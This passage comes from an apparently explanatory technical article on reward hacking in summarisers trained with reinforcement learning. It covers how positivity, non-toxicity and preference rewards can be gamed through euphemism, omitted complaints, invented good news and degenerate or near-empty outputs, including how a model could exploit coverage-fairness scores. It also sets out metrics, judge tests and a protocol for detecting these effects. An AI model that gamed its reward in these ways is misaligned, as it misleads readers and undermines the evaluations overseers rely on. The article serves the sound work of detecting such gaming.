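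The human judgements used to train preference rewards are another possible cause. Stiennon and colleagues, whose Reddit data many later researchers have used, gave their labellers six criteria for a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and matching the style of the post came last. A reward model trained on such judgements is unlikely to penalise a calm summary of a furious post if the facts are right.

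When the goal is non-toxicity, some softening may start before reward training. Yu and colleagues note that the rewrites in existing detoxification datasets often deviate from the original author's stance. A model fine-tuned on those examples would already be fairly likely to write a mild version of an angry opinion, and a non-toxicity reward would only have to strengthen that tendency.

### A course exercise with a hate-speech classifier

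A widely copied exercise from *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, an online course by the education company DeepLearning.AI, looks like a direct test of a non-toxicity reward in summarisation. The exercise's title mentions "more-positive summaries", but the reward measures hate speech, not sentiment. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernando, 2023) is a published version that includes outputs.

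The exercise starts with a FLAN-T5 model of about 250 million parameters that can already summarise conversations. A classifier from Meta gives each text separate raw scores for "not hate" and "hate". PPO uses the "not hate" score as the reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Two sentences that Fernando uses to demonstrate the classifier show how this reward could encourage euphemism. A summary in which someone tells Tommy that he "didn't like the movie" scores 3.11. One in which the speaker calls the movie "terrible, dumb and stupid" scores −0.69, and the classifier assigns it a 74% probability of being hateful, although it attacks only a film. If the speaker really used those words, the second summary is more faithful, but with β at 1, the gap of 3.8 would multiply the odds of the milder summary by about 45.

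In the exercise itself, the gap is probably smaller because the classifier scores the conversation and the summary as one text, most of which the model doesn't control. Including the conversation doesn't make the reward measure faithfulness, because the classifier scores the combined text for hate without comparing the summary to the conversation.

The conversations come from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues about topics such as hats, flights and job searches. They contain hardly any abuse for the model to learn to avoid. The average toxicity before training was 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training covered only 160 summaries, in 10 batches of 16.

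After training, the average toxicity was 0.043, so it had apparently risen by almost half. But Fernando measured it on only 11 conversations, with one randomly sampled summary each. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, which is larger than the difference itself. Learners who posted their results on the course forum had similar trouble:

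- In *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, the average rose from 0.027 to 0.044.
- In *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, one learner reports a rise from 0.031 to 0.036 and another an improvement of 0.38%.
- In *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, it fell from 0.042 to 0.018.
- In *Feedback on Lab 3*, a learner who restarted the exercise and ran it again got a worse result, a rise from 0.025 to 0.042.

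Some learners also noticed strange summaries and suspected reward hacking. In *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results*, one learner thought the KL penalty had failed to prevent it. Someone replied that it did look like hacking, but that the data wasn't toxic to begin with. In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, the biggest gain in reward, about 0.6, came from two harmless summaries of a phone call about a sick mother, and the learner saw no meaningful improvement.

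Fernando's outputs suggest a simpler explanation. The notebook prints summaries of 20 conversations from before and after training, sorted by the change in reward, so the apparent successes come first. The reward rose for 8 of the 20 and fell for 12. The biggest gain was on a couple's argument about cigarettes. The model's summary of it before training was garbled and included the word "rape", so almost any other summary would have scored higher.

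One result looks like a euphemism. In one conversation, two people come home to find a break-in, and the trained model's summary describes a television, a stereo and other items as "borrowed". The reward went up by 0.20. But in another conversation, colleagues discuss the firing of a man named Richard, and the trained model wrote that Richard had "stopped at her job" and that someone named Bush had been fired. That reward went down by 0.28. A small model that makes this many random mistakes will sometimes use a soft word for a harsh event without being trained to do so.

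The training log isn't evidence that the model had moved far from its starting point either. Since the model began as a copy of the reference model, the KL divergence should have started near zero and grown. Instead, the logged value was 29.3 for the first batch and 24.0 for the last, so it probably reflects something other than training. To make a case for reward hacking, a learner would need a steadily rising reward and a feature that becomes more common as the reward rises, as the ellipsis did in the translation experiment by Pang and colleagues.

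A better version of the exercise would start from abusive text. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* uses the same classifier but keeps only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, to give the model more to learn from. On 400 toxic test prompts, the average score of a 2.7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.188 to 0.092, while that of a 6-billion-parameter model fell only from 0.170 to 0.151. These models continue text rather than summarise it. Applying the same filter to a summariser's sources, such as abusive complaints, would test whether the model removes the insults and keeps the complaint.

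### Omission and near-empty text

An omitted complaint is harder to notice than a reworded one, because nothing in the summary looks odd. The evidence that a reward can teach a summariser to omit things comes from a different task. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that condenses several kinds of information about a user into a short profile. One version of the reward was the log probability of the correct label in a prediction task, given the profile. With this reward, the profiles covered mostly the user's activities and included little from the other sources, which the paper calls a "selection effect".

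The omitted information added too little to that reward to be worth including. A complaint lowers a positivity score, so the incentive to drop it should be stronger. However, the paper describes the effect from reading the profiles and doesn't count the omissions, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect might be for complaints.

The extreme form of omission is a nearly empty summary. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to explain whether content broke the rules and then give a verdict, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content. A summariser trained with a non-toxicity reward is in a similar position, because each extra sentence might be toxic and none can raise the reward. The KL penalty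 would discourage very short summaries only to the extent that they are unlikely under the reference model.

The closest case in summarisation involves a reward for being entertaining. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (2024) used PPO to train a model to write amusing summaries of Reddit posts, with synthetic preferences in place of human ones. One output, a four-word sentence in which the writer insults herself, earned a reward of 5.03. Another, which repeated a single self-insulting phrase, earned 7.75. Other examples in the same comparison scored −0.76 and 0.90. Entertainment, like positivity, is a matter of style, and the model could score well while telling the reader almost nothing about the post. A toxicity classifier would have caught both of these outputs because they contain swearing, but it would not flag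 an uninformative summary such as "A customer describes a kettle."

Not every reward leads to visible gaming. For *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries from models they had trained with a topic-based reward. They found no excessive repetition of topic words, and they think a length penalty helped. This is decent evidence against word-stuffing in that system, but a check for repeated words would not show whether a summary had left out a complaint.

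### Over-optimised summaries of Reddit posts

Most of the summaries in the kettle table are smooth enough to fool a reader. But a summariser optimised strongly enough against its reward can stop making sense, as Stiennon and colleagues found with a reward for human preference. Their models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and labellers judged how well each summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The researchers trained a reward model on those judgements, then used PPO with KL penalties of different strengths to produce models that had optimised it to different degrees.

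People's preference for the summaries rose with light optimisation, then fell with further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted continuing gains. Eventually, people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. The result is good evidence that the rise and fall is real because people judged the summaries, whereas Gao and colleagues later drew their curves using another model as the judge.

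The most heavily optimised model reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need around 10¹⁰⁹ samples per summary to reach the same divergence. In a typical sample, a post about a landlord who has failed to fix a fridge for a month becomes "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a complaint about the "dumbass" landlord and the words "pls halp". All eight printed samples contain "dumbass" and the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting". The model used the same high-scoring style for posts about gymnastics, debt and girlfriends. The researchers note that the summaries still give the rough gist of the posts.

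Some of that style may come from the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but a later reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A smaller reward model also favoured requests for advice, which are common on Reddit. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time. The pleas for help in the over-optimised samples could be an exaggerated effect of the same bias, although those samples come from training against an earlier reward model.

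This model's summaries became ruder and more negative, the opposite of what a positivity or non-toxicity reward would encourage. Adding a toxicity classifier to the reward would probably get rid of "dumbass", but the classifier would be much less likely to penalise "postponees" or the rest of the template.

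## How can the gaming be detected by comparing texts?

"Pls halp" is easy to spot in a summary, but "could seal a little better" looks like ordinary prose until someone reads the review. To find this kind of gaming, a developer has to compare each summary with its source, and compare summaries from before and after reward training. Some measures compare only tone and others compare content, and the developer needs both to tell whether a model has reworded a complaint, dropped it or invented something to offset it.

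### Comparing sentiment labels

The simplest measure is the framing-change fraction, which Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) define in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* A classifier labels every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the fraction is the share of source-summary pairs whose labels differ. The fraction doesn't show the direction of a change, so Alessa and colleagues also count each kind of change separately, such as negative to neutral.

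Krasitskii and colleagues use two other measures. Sentiment variance is the spread of the sentiment scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the mix of labels among the sources, P, with the mix among the summaries, Q, by measuring how far each is from their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL( P ‖ M ) + ½ · KL( Q ‖ M )

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 bits if the mixes are identical and 1 bit if they share no labels.

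Suppose a batch has ten reviews, of which 6 are positive, 1 is neutral and 3 are negative. After reward training, the summaries of all three negative reviews come out neutral, and the other labels stay the same. Three of the ten pairs have changed, so the framing-change fraction is 0.3. In the order positive, neutral, negative, P is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), Q is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and M is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The two KL terms are then

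KL( P ‖ M ) = 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.25) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3 / 0.15) ≈ 0.168

KL( Q ‖ M ) = 0.4 · log₂(0.4 / 0.25) ≈ 0.271

and half their sum is about 0.22 bits. The table compares this outcome with others. For the mean and variance, a positive text scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1.

| Labels of the ten summaries | Framing-change fraction | Divergence (bits) | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
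| Same as the sources | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| The 3 negatives become neutral | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| The 3 negatives become positive | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 positive and 1 negative swap labels | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| All 10 are neutral | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 are positive | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |

Turning three complaints into praise gives a lower divergence than making them neutral, although it misleads readers more. The formula treats the labels as unordered categories, and three extra positives change the mix less because there are already six. If one positive and one negative summary swap labels, the mix stays the same and the divergence is zero, even though both now misrepresent their reviews.

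The variance falls to zero whether all the summaries turn neutral or all turn positive. A fall in variance alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become more neutral, but the mean score distinguishes the two cases. Papers also define variance differently. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* uses the spread of scores across a data set, while *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, by the same group, uses the spread within a text. The multilingual paper gives a variance of 0.51 for PPO in one table and 0.121 in another, so readers can compare such figures only within a table.

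A summary can omit a complaint without changing any number in the table. Suppose one of the six positive reviews praises a kettle but warns that the handle gets hot enough to burn someone. If the summary keeps the praise and omits the warning, both texts are still positive, so the fraction and the divergence are both zero.

Calculating the divergence for each pair and then averaging solves the problem of swapped labels. It can also detect shifts too small to change a label, because it compares the probabilities that a classifier gives every label. If a review is 80% likely to be negative and 15% likely to be neutral, and its summary is 55% likely to be negative and 40% likely to be neutral, both texts are labelled negative, but the divergence between them is about 0.06 bits. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether their divergence figures match people's judgements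 of how well a summary preserves sentiment.

The classifier's mistakes affect all these measures. Alessa and colleagues labelled texts with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a test on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings, which they took as correct, 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if every summary kept the tone of its source. That is close to the 14.5% to 16% they measured for three of their four summarisers on Amazon reviews. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label, so the classifier should produce fewer false changes than this. A developer can remove much of this error by running the same classifier on the reference model's summaries and using only the difference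 between the two models' results.

### Coverage of positive and negative opinions

Some summarisers condense many reviews of a product into one paragraph. Such a model can raise its positivity score by describing the satisfied customers and skipping the others. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, a study of prompts for fairer summaries, measured this kind of imbalance with four metrics. Three come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. They compare each group's share of the source text, p, with its share of the summary, q:

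- **Binary unfair rate (BUR)** is the share of summaries in which at least one group gets less than 80% of its due, so that q < 0.8 · p. Developers can choose a different threshold.
- **Unfair error rate (UER)** is the average shortfall, max(0, p − q), over the groups.
- **Second-order fairness (SOF)** is the average distance between each group's shortfall and the mean shortfall. It shows whether the same group bears most of the loss.
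- **Second-order SPD** uses a classifier to label the opinion in each sentence of the summary and compares the mix with the source. A value of 0 is fair and 1 or −1 is extreme, according to *Less Is More?* (2025), by the same three researchers.

For example, suppose negative reviews make up 40% of the source text but only 20% of the summary. They needed at least 32%, so BUR counts the summary as unfair. The shortfalls are 0 for the positive reviews and 0.2 for the negative ones, which gives a UER of 0.1. SOF is also 0.1, and with only two groups it always equals UER. (*REFER* describes BUR as the share of fair summaries, but the original formula counts the unfair ones, and *REFER* itself treats lower values as better.)

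The hard part is deciding which group each piece of the summary came from. Zhang and colleagues tried both exact word matching and learned similarity measures. Huang and colleagues first used a language model to split each sentence into single-opinion statements, so that "it looks good but leaks" counts once for each side. These metrics can detect a missing complaint, but they are less likely to detect one that the model has softened, because "could seal a little better" probably resembles the reviews about leaks closely enough to count as covering them.

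Proportional metrics also reward repetition. If most of the positive reviews praise the same feature, a summary may have to mention it twice to give positive reviews their full share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, avoid this by measuring how many reviews support each sentence. They split the summary into sentences that each state a single fact. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then gives the probability that each review supports each sentence. Their Equal Coverage score is the average gap between the support from each group of reviews and the support from all reviews.

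Averaging Equal Coverage over many summaries can hide a consistent slant. Suppose model A favours positive reviews in half of its summaries and negative reviews in the other half, while model B always favours positive reviews, and every slant is the same size. The two models get the same average Equal Coverage score. Li and colleagues therefore add Coverage Parity, which averages the signed gaps across all summaries, so that model A's gaps cancel out but model B's slant still shows. Coverage Parity is well suited to detecting the effect of a positivity reward because the reward always pushes in the same direction.

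A model could exploit both scores if they became part of a reward. The summary "These customers describe a kettle" counts as perfectly fair because every review fully supports it. Invented good news can also improve the score. If a one-sentence summary favours the positive reviews, adding a second sentence that no review supports halves the average support from each group, and therefore the measured gap.

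### Checking claims one at a time

A claim-by-claim check has to run in both directions. Checking each claim in the summary against the source finds invented good news, and checking each claim in the source against the summary finds dropped complaints. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks the task into narrow questions for a language model, including whether the summary exaggerates the strength or certainty of a finding and whether it omits a qualification that changes the meaning. To detect gaming of a positivity reward, a developer should also ask whether the summary makes a complaint sound weaker than it was.

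The first section's kettle review makes four main claims, about the handle, the burn, the ignored emails and whether other people should buy the kettle. The previous section's euphemistic summary was "The handle came away early, the buyer felt some heat, and support has yet to reply." A check for unsupported claims would pass this summary, because the review supports every part of it, since a burn does involve heat and nobody from support has replied. Checking each of the review's claims against the summary shows that it softened three of them and dropped the warning to other shoppers.

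Plain accuracy is a misleading score for a checker of summaries, because most claims in most summaries have no errors. If 95% of sentences have no errors, a checker that approves every sentence is 95% accurate. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for finding errors in summaries of dialogue, instead uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the checker's accuracy on sentences with errors and its accuracy on sentences without them. A checker that approves every sentence then scores 50%.

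### Comparing word frequencies

A developer can find some changes without a sentiment classifier by having the reference model and the trained model summarize the same sources, then counting how many of each model's summaries contain each word. Suppose "lovely" appears in 40 of 2,000 summaries before training and 320 after it. That eightfold increase is worth investigating even if nobody had suspected the word. Counting summaries rather than occurrences prevents one repetitive summary from distorting the result.

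Words that became rarer matter just as much. If "refund" falls from 300 summaries to 120 while the sources stay the same, the model is either leaving out the refused refunds or describing them differently. Someone should read the affected pairs to find out which. This kind of search would have found OpenAI's goblins and the ellipses in the translation experiment by Pang and colleagues.

Counting individual words and phrases is less sensitive to changes spread over many words. A model that replaces "leaks" with a different gentle phrase each time may not make any single phrase much more common. Grouping words can help. Krasitskii and colleagues identify sentiment-bearing words with a dictionary and a classifier, and a developer could compare the total frequency of all such words before and after training. In a search over 5,000 words, about 50 will also pass a test at the 1% level by chance,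 so the developer should repeat the count on a second set of sources.

### Asking people

Human ratings are the closest measure of what readers would notice, but what they can measure depends on the instructions. Raters who see only the summary can judge its tone, but to judge what it left out they must also see the source, which means much more reading.

How much raters agree depends on what they are asked. When Krasitskii and colleagues asked three people how neutral summaries were, the agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) asked three people to read eight reviews and choose the fairer of two summaries, and agreement was only 0.40. The comparison is rough because the studies used different statistics and tasks, but people plausibly find tone easier to judge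 than balance. Separate questions about tone, invented claims and missing complaints should therefore give clearer answers than a single question about fairness.

Human-written summaries aren't a safe standard of comparison either. Zhang and colleagues found that those in their data sets often underrepresented some groups of opinions too.

### Why the judge has to be independent

If the classifier that supplied the reward also judges the result, it will tend to repeat its own mistakes. A different classifier can make the same mistakes if it relies on the same words. Suppose the reward classifier treats the phrase "firm returns policy" as good news. Judge A does too and misclassifies 90% of the texts that contain the phrase, while judge B misclassifies 10%. Ordinary test texts seldom contain it, so the two judges look about equally accurate on those texts. If 80 of every 100 summaries contain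 the phrase after training, judge A misclassifies 72 of those 80 and judge B misclassifies 8.

Even with a shared cue, a word-sensitive classifier can detect that a negative review has a positive summary, because the cheerful words did change the tone. But it can't distinguish a summary that describes better news from one that describes the same news more cheerfully. The problem is worse if the developer has rewarded the model for matching the sentiment of the source, as in one of the repairs to the leaking-kettle example. The model could learn to write summaries whose classifier scores match those of their sources, even though a human reader would find the tones different. The same classifier would then detect almost no framing changes.

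Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi used Equal Coverage to choose the better summary in each training pair, and weighted the pairs to improve balance across the whole collection. For one model's summaries of Amazon reviews, Coverage Parity fell from 1.89 to 0.42 (lower is fairer). Because training had targeted these measures, the improvement could in principle have been gaming, so checking it required outside evidence. Human raters preferred the researchers' method to ordinary DPO in 18 of 30 pairs and preferred DPO in 9. This supports a real improvement, although the sample is small and the raters did not compare the trained models with the untrained ones.

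A language model used as the judge isn't necessarily independent. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 judgements from nine small language models that compared human summaries with machine ones. For all but one of the models, the less the two summaries overlapped in wording, the more the model favoured the machine's. A judge with this preference might fail to flag a summary whose machine-like tone people would find odd.

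### Testing a judge with paired texts

A developer can find out what a judge responds to by changing only the tone or only the facts of a text. The two texts in a tone-only pair report the same facts in different tones, while those in a content-only pair report different facts in the same tone. The table gives examples for the kettle whose handle broke.

| Pair | Text A | Text B | Should a judge of tone see a difference? | Should a judge of facts see a difference? |
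|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | "The handle broke and burned the buyer." | "Infuriatingly, the handle broke and burned the buyer." | Yes | No |
| Content only | "The handle broke and burned the buyer." | "The lid broke and burned the buyer." | No | Yes |
| Identical | "The handle broke and burned the buyer." | "The handle broke and burned the buyer." | No | No |

Pairs of texts in which the wording conflicts with the content are especially useful for detecting gaming of a positivity reward. One reviewer might praise a "charming kettle with a delightfully detachable handle", and another might report flatly that the handle has stayed on for a year. A judge that picks the charming kettle as the better product is probably relying on the adjectives. Softened complaints need a separate human-labeled set, because softening a complaint to "felt some heat" changes both its tone and the seriousness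 of the claim.

Several research groups have used designs like these. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests judges of scientific ideas on the same idea written in different styles. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changes only spelling and punctuation, using rules that never add, remove or reorder content words. These rules should preserve the meaning, though the researchers didn't verify this for every text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges received two identical summaries labeled as coming from different sources, and declined to choose in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. This is reassuring, but the test was easy, since the judges only had to notice that the two texts were the same. When the summaries differed, changing the labels could shift the judges' choices, which is a good reason to hide from a judge which model wrote each text.

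*Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of texts with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five language models used as judges preferred the formatted version in 73% to 97% of cases. On the same 30 pairs, two people preferred it 57% of the time on average. The result shows that a judge can respond strongly to presentation even when the content is the same, although the test varied formatting rather than sentiment.

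### How reliable are language-model judges?

Language models broadly agree with people on the overall quality of summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had five models rate summaries on qualities such as faithfulness and conciseness, excluded each model's ratings of its own work, and reached much the same ranking as human raters. The models might still miss a softened complaint, because a summary can be informative, coherent and concise while describing a burn as "some heat".

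Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tried to separate tone from facts directly. They asked a model to interpret statistical results under four instructions, from neutral to "brutally critical", and collected 480 reports. A language-model judge compared each report with the correct interpretation, and flagged wrong conclusions separately from right conclusions written in the wrong tone.

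The judge separated tone from conclusions as intended when critical instructions accompanied data with a misleading pattern, flagging the tone of 25 of 30 reports and the conclusion of none. But when the same instructions accompanied data with a real effect, the judge flagged the conclusions of 29 of 30 reports as wrong and also gave all 30 the "tone-only" flag, which is supposed to mean that the conclusion is right. The judge's instructions allowed it to raise both flags, so the count of "tone-only" changes includes reports that got the facts wrong. Asking the judge one question with mutually exclusive answers (no change, tone only, facts only, or both) would avoid the overlap.

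A language-model judge's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Balani and Panda cite a 2026 experiment by Hwang and colleagues in which 14 judges assessed the same content through a positively and a negatively phrased question. Some judges gave inconsistent answers up to 66% of the time. To check for sentiment gaming, a developer could ask both "Does the summary preserve the complaint?" and "Does the summary weaken the complaint?" and have a person review any contradictory answers.

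Judges are also inconsistent when choosing between two similar summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four models judge the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

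After length was controlled for, the order of the summaries was the main remaining problem. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them answer "equal" and making them assess each criterion before deciding cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

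*Judging the Judges* found almost no effect of order in its five models. Zarei and colleagues may have found a different result because they compared summaries that were very similar in content and length, which left the judges with little besides order to base a choice on. Summaries from before and after light reward training are likely to be similar too, so a developer is more likely to get this less favourable result. Zarei and colleagues measured only the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

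None of these experiments measured how often a judge notices that a summary has softened a complaint. The earlier finding that language models judge toxicity better than lost meaning is another reason not to assume that a judge will notice. Until someone publishes a test of this, developers will have to measure their judge's accuracy on their own paired texts.

### A protocol for comparing summaries before and after training

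1. **Set aside the sources before training.** Include plenty of negative and mixed reviews, since positive ones rarely reveal gaming. If the share of softened complaints rises from 10% to 20%, the increase is about 3.5 standard errors with 300 negative reviews but only about 1.1 with 30.

2. **Generate the summaries.** Run the reference model and the trained model on the same sources with the same prompt and sampling settings. Run the reference model a second time as well, because the differences between its two runs show how much variation to expect by chance. If possible, include versions of the model from several points in training.

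3. **Record the lengths.** Do this before imposing any length limit, because summaries that shrink during training may be a sign of gaming. For later comparisons by a judge, use pairs of similar length.

4. **Choose and test the judges.** Exclude the reward classifier and anything trained on the same labels. Try the remaining candidates on tone-only, content-only and identical pairs, and on softened complaints that people have labelled. Report misses and false alarms separately.

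5. **Compare the tone.** For each model, calculate the framing-change fraction in each direction, the mean score, the variance and the average divergence per pair. Compare the trained model's figures with the reference model's, and report negative, mixed and positive sources separately.

6. **Compare the claims.** List the claims in each source and mark each one as kept, softened, dropped or contradicted. Then mark any claim in the summary that the source doesn't support. For summaries of several reviews, add Coverage Parity to see whether one side loses out consistently.

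7. **Compare the words.** List the words whose frequency rose or fell most, confirm the list on new sources and read examples of each.

8. **Ask people about a sample.** Hide which model wrote each summary and randomise the order. Include some pairs on which the automatic judges disagreed and some random pairs, because a sample made up only of suspicious cases can't show how common the problem is.

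9. **Look for the cause.** If tone changes while the claims stay the same, the model has probably learned to reword. If complaints disappear or unsupported good news appears, it has changed the content as well. To test whether the sentiment or toxicity reward is responsible, train another copy with that reward removed and everything else unchanged, and repeat the comparison.

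## What do the reward model and the network's internals reveal?

Besides comparing texts, a developer who has the reward model can test it before training starts by scoring chosen texts. A developer who has the trained model's weights can check what changed inside the network. Most evidence from these methods comes from tasks other than summarisation, so it shows more about what a reward can encourage than about what summarisers do.

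### Scoring every one-word answer

A model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers can test every single-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. The reward models had learned from comparisons between answers, not from sentiment labels, so any link between score and sentiment is a by-product.

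One of the models gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to words for violence, slurs and some terms for minority groups. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues measured the link with sentiment using two expert-compiled word lists. One marks words as positive or negative, and the other, AFINN-111, rates them from −5 to 5. The reward models scored positive words higher on both lists, as they should when the question asks for the greatest thing ever. Less predictably, the score rose faster with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. The difference was statistically significant across the ten models (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05), and eight showed it individually. But the ten models came from five developers and two families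 of base model, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

A steeper slope among positive words could affect which kind of gaming raises the score most. Suppose each AFINN point adds 0.5 to the score among positive words and 0.2 among negative ones (invented figures). Praise that is two points stronger scores 1.0 higher, while a complaint that is two points milder scores 0.4 higher. With β at 0.2, the formula for the optimal model multiplies the odds of the stronger praise by e⁵, or about 148, and the odds of the milder complaint by e², or about 7. Such a reward would encourage the model to strengthen praise, as in changing "a good kettle" to "a wonderful kettle", more than to soften complaints, as in describing a burn as "some heat".

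The pattern changed when Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words now scored higher, and on average the slope was steeper among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this individually. So these reward models don't simply favor positive words. A sentiment classifier that receives only the answer would give "despair" the same low score whatever the question. A reward model that responds to the question might also score an angry summary of an angry review well, but one-word answers can't show whether it does.

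### Evasive answers and formatting

Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both the "best" and the "worst" prompts. Longer answers showed a similar pattern. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers on the smallest of the ten models by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring strings they found for "What is the worst thing ever?" was ungrammatical but included the words "Never measurable, debated". The researchers suggest that the reward model may avoid negative sentiment even where it would be appropriate.

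They also note that the best answers to the "worst" prompt generally scored lower than the best answers to the "best" prompt. That gap alone wouldn't make a trained model more positive, because a difference that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the optimal model. Differences between answers to the same prompt do affect it, so the evasive answers are more worrying. If a reward model also scored "customers have mixed views" above "it leaks", a summariser could learn to be vague about complaints without any explicit reward for positivity.

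The search also found a formatting cue. As an answer to the original question, "LOVE" scored about 4.6, but the same word in bold, marked by double asterisks, scored about 9.0. With β at 1, a gap that size would multiply the odds of the bold version by nearly 90. Other high-scoring text was unlikely to come from an ordinary language model, such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!". A KL penalty would suppress most such text, so training wouldn't necessarily find the high-scoring text that a search of the reward model finds.

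The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, five of the ten reward models still showed this bias under the "greatest" prompt and eight under the "worst" prompt. The reference model already gives common words a high probability, so a reward with this bias would favour them twice, which may contribute to generic writing.

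### What one-word tests leave out

To compare the scores with human opinion, Christian and colleagues used a website where people choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. They collected about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The rank correlation between a reward model and the human ranking averaged 0.29, where 1 means identical order. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it about 320th on average. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first.

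Agreement with the human ranking was weaker among the lowest 100 items (0.08) than among the highest 100 (0.19). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. This fits the flatter slope among negative words and suggests that such models may not reliably distinguish a minor fault from a dangerous one. However, the site's users weren't a representative sample, and they also saw pictures.

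The larger problem with one-word tests is that a single word has no syntax and almost no context. "Delightfully" may raise a score by itself but lower it in "delightfully detachable handle", and a one-word test would miss the difference. Christian and colleagues did not formally test framing effects in longer answers. They also say it is unclear how these biases interact with the language model and the KL penalty during training. A developer can use the word scores to identify words that may bias the reward model, then test each one by inserting it into full summaries without changing the facts.

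Some of the biases exist before a reward model is trained on preference data. The choice of base model helped explain which reward models ranked words alike. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed this up and found that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, such as "love". The instruction-tuned and pretrained language models they were built on already differed in the same way. Two reward models can therefore share a bias even if their developers collected preferences separately, so it makes sense to check that an independent judge has a different base model from the reward model.

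### Compressing the reward model

Word scores depend on which words someone tests. Another method is to examine how the reward model represents whole outputs internally and flag those that look unlike normal ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) do this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with InfoRM, a reward model that has to compress each text into a limited internal representation before scoring it.

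One part of InfoRM, the encoder, turns a prompt and its answer into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256, with some random noise added. Another part, the decoder, computes the score from that list alone. Writing X for a pair of texts, S for their compressed representation and Y for the human choice between them, training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the representation for predicting people's choices. The second charges it for any other information it carries about the texts. (Miao and colleagues call the constant c β, but it isn't the weight of the KL penalty on the language model.) Neither term can be computed exactly, so in practice they train on the likelihood of the human choices, minus a cost for moving the representation away from pure noise.

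InfoRM's bottleneck should discard features that don't help predict preferences. The paper's main example is length, and models trained with InfoRM did write substantially shorter answers than models trained with a standard reward model. But the bottleneck may keep a misleading feature if it helps predict preferences. For example, if labellers tended to choose answers that happened to be cheerful, cheerfulness would help predict their choices.

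### Flagging unusual outputs

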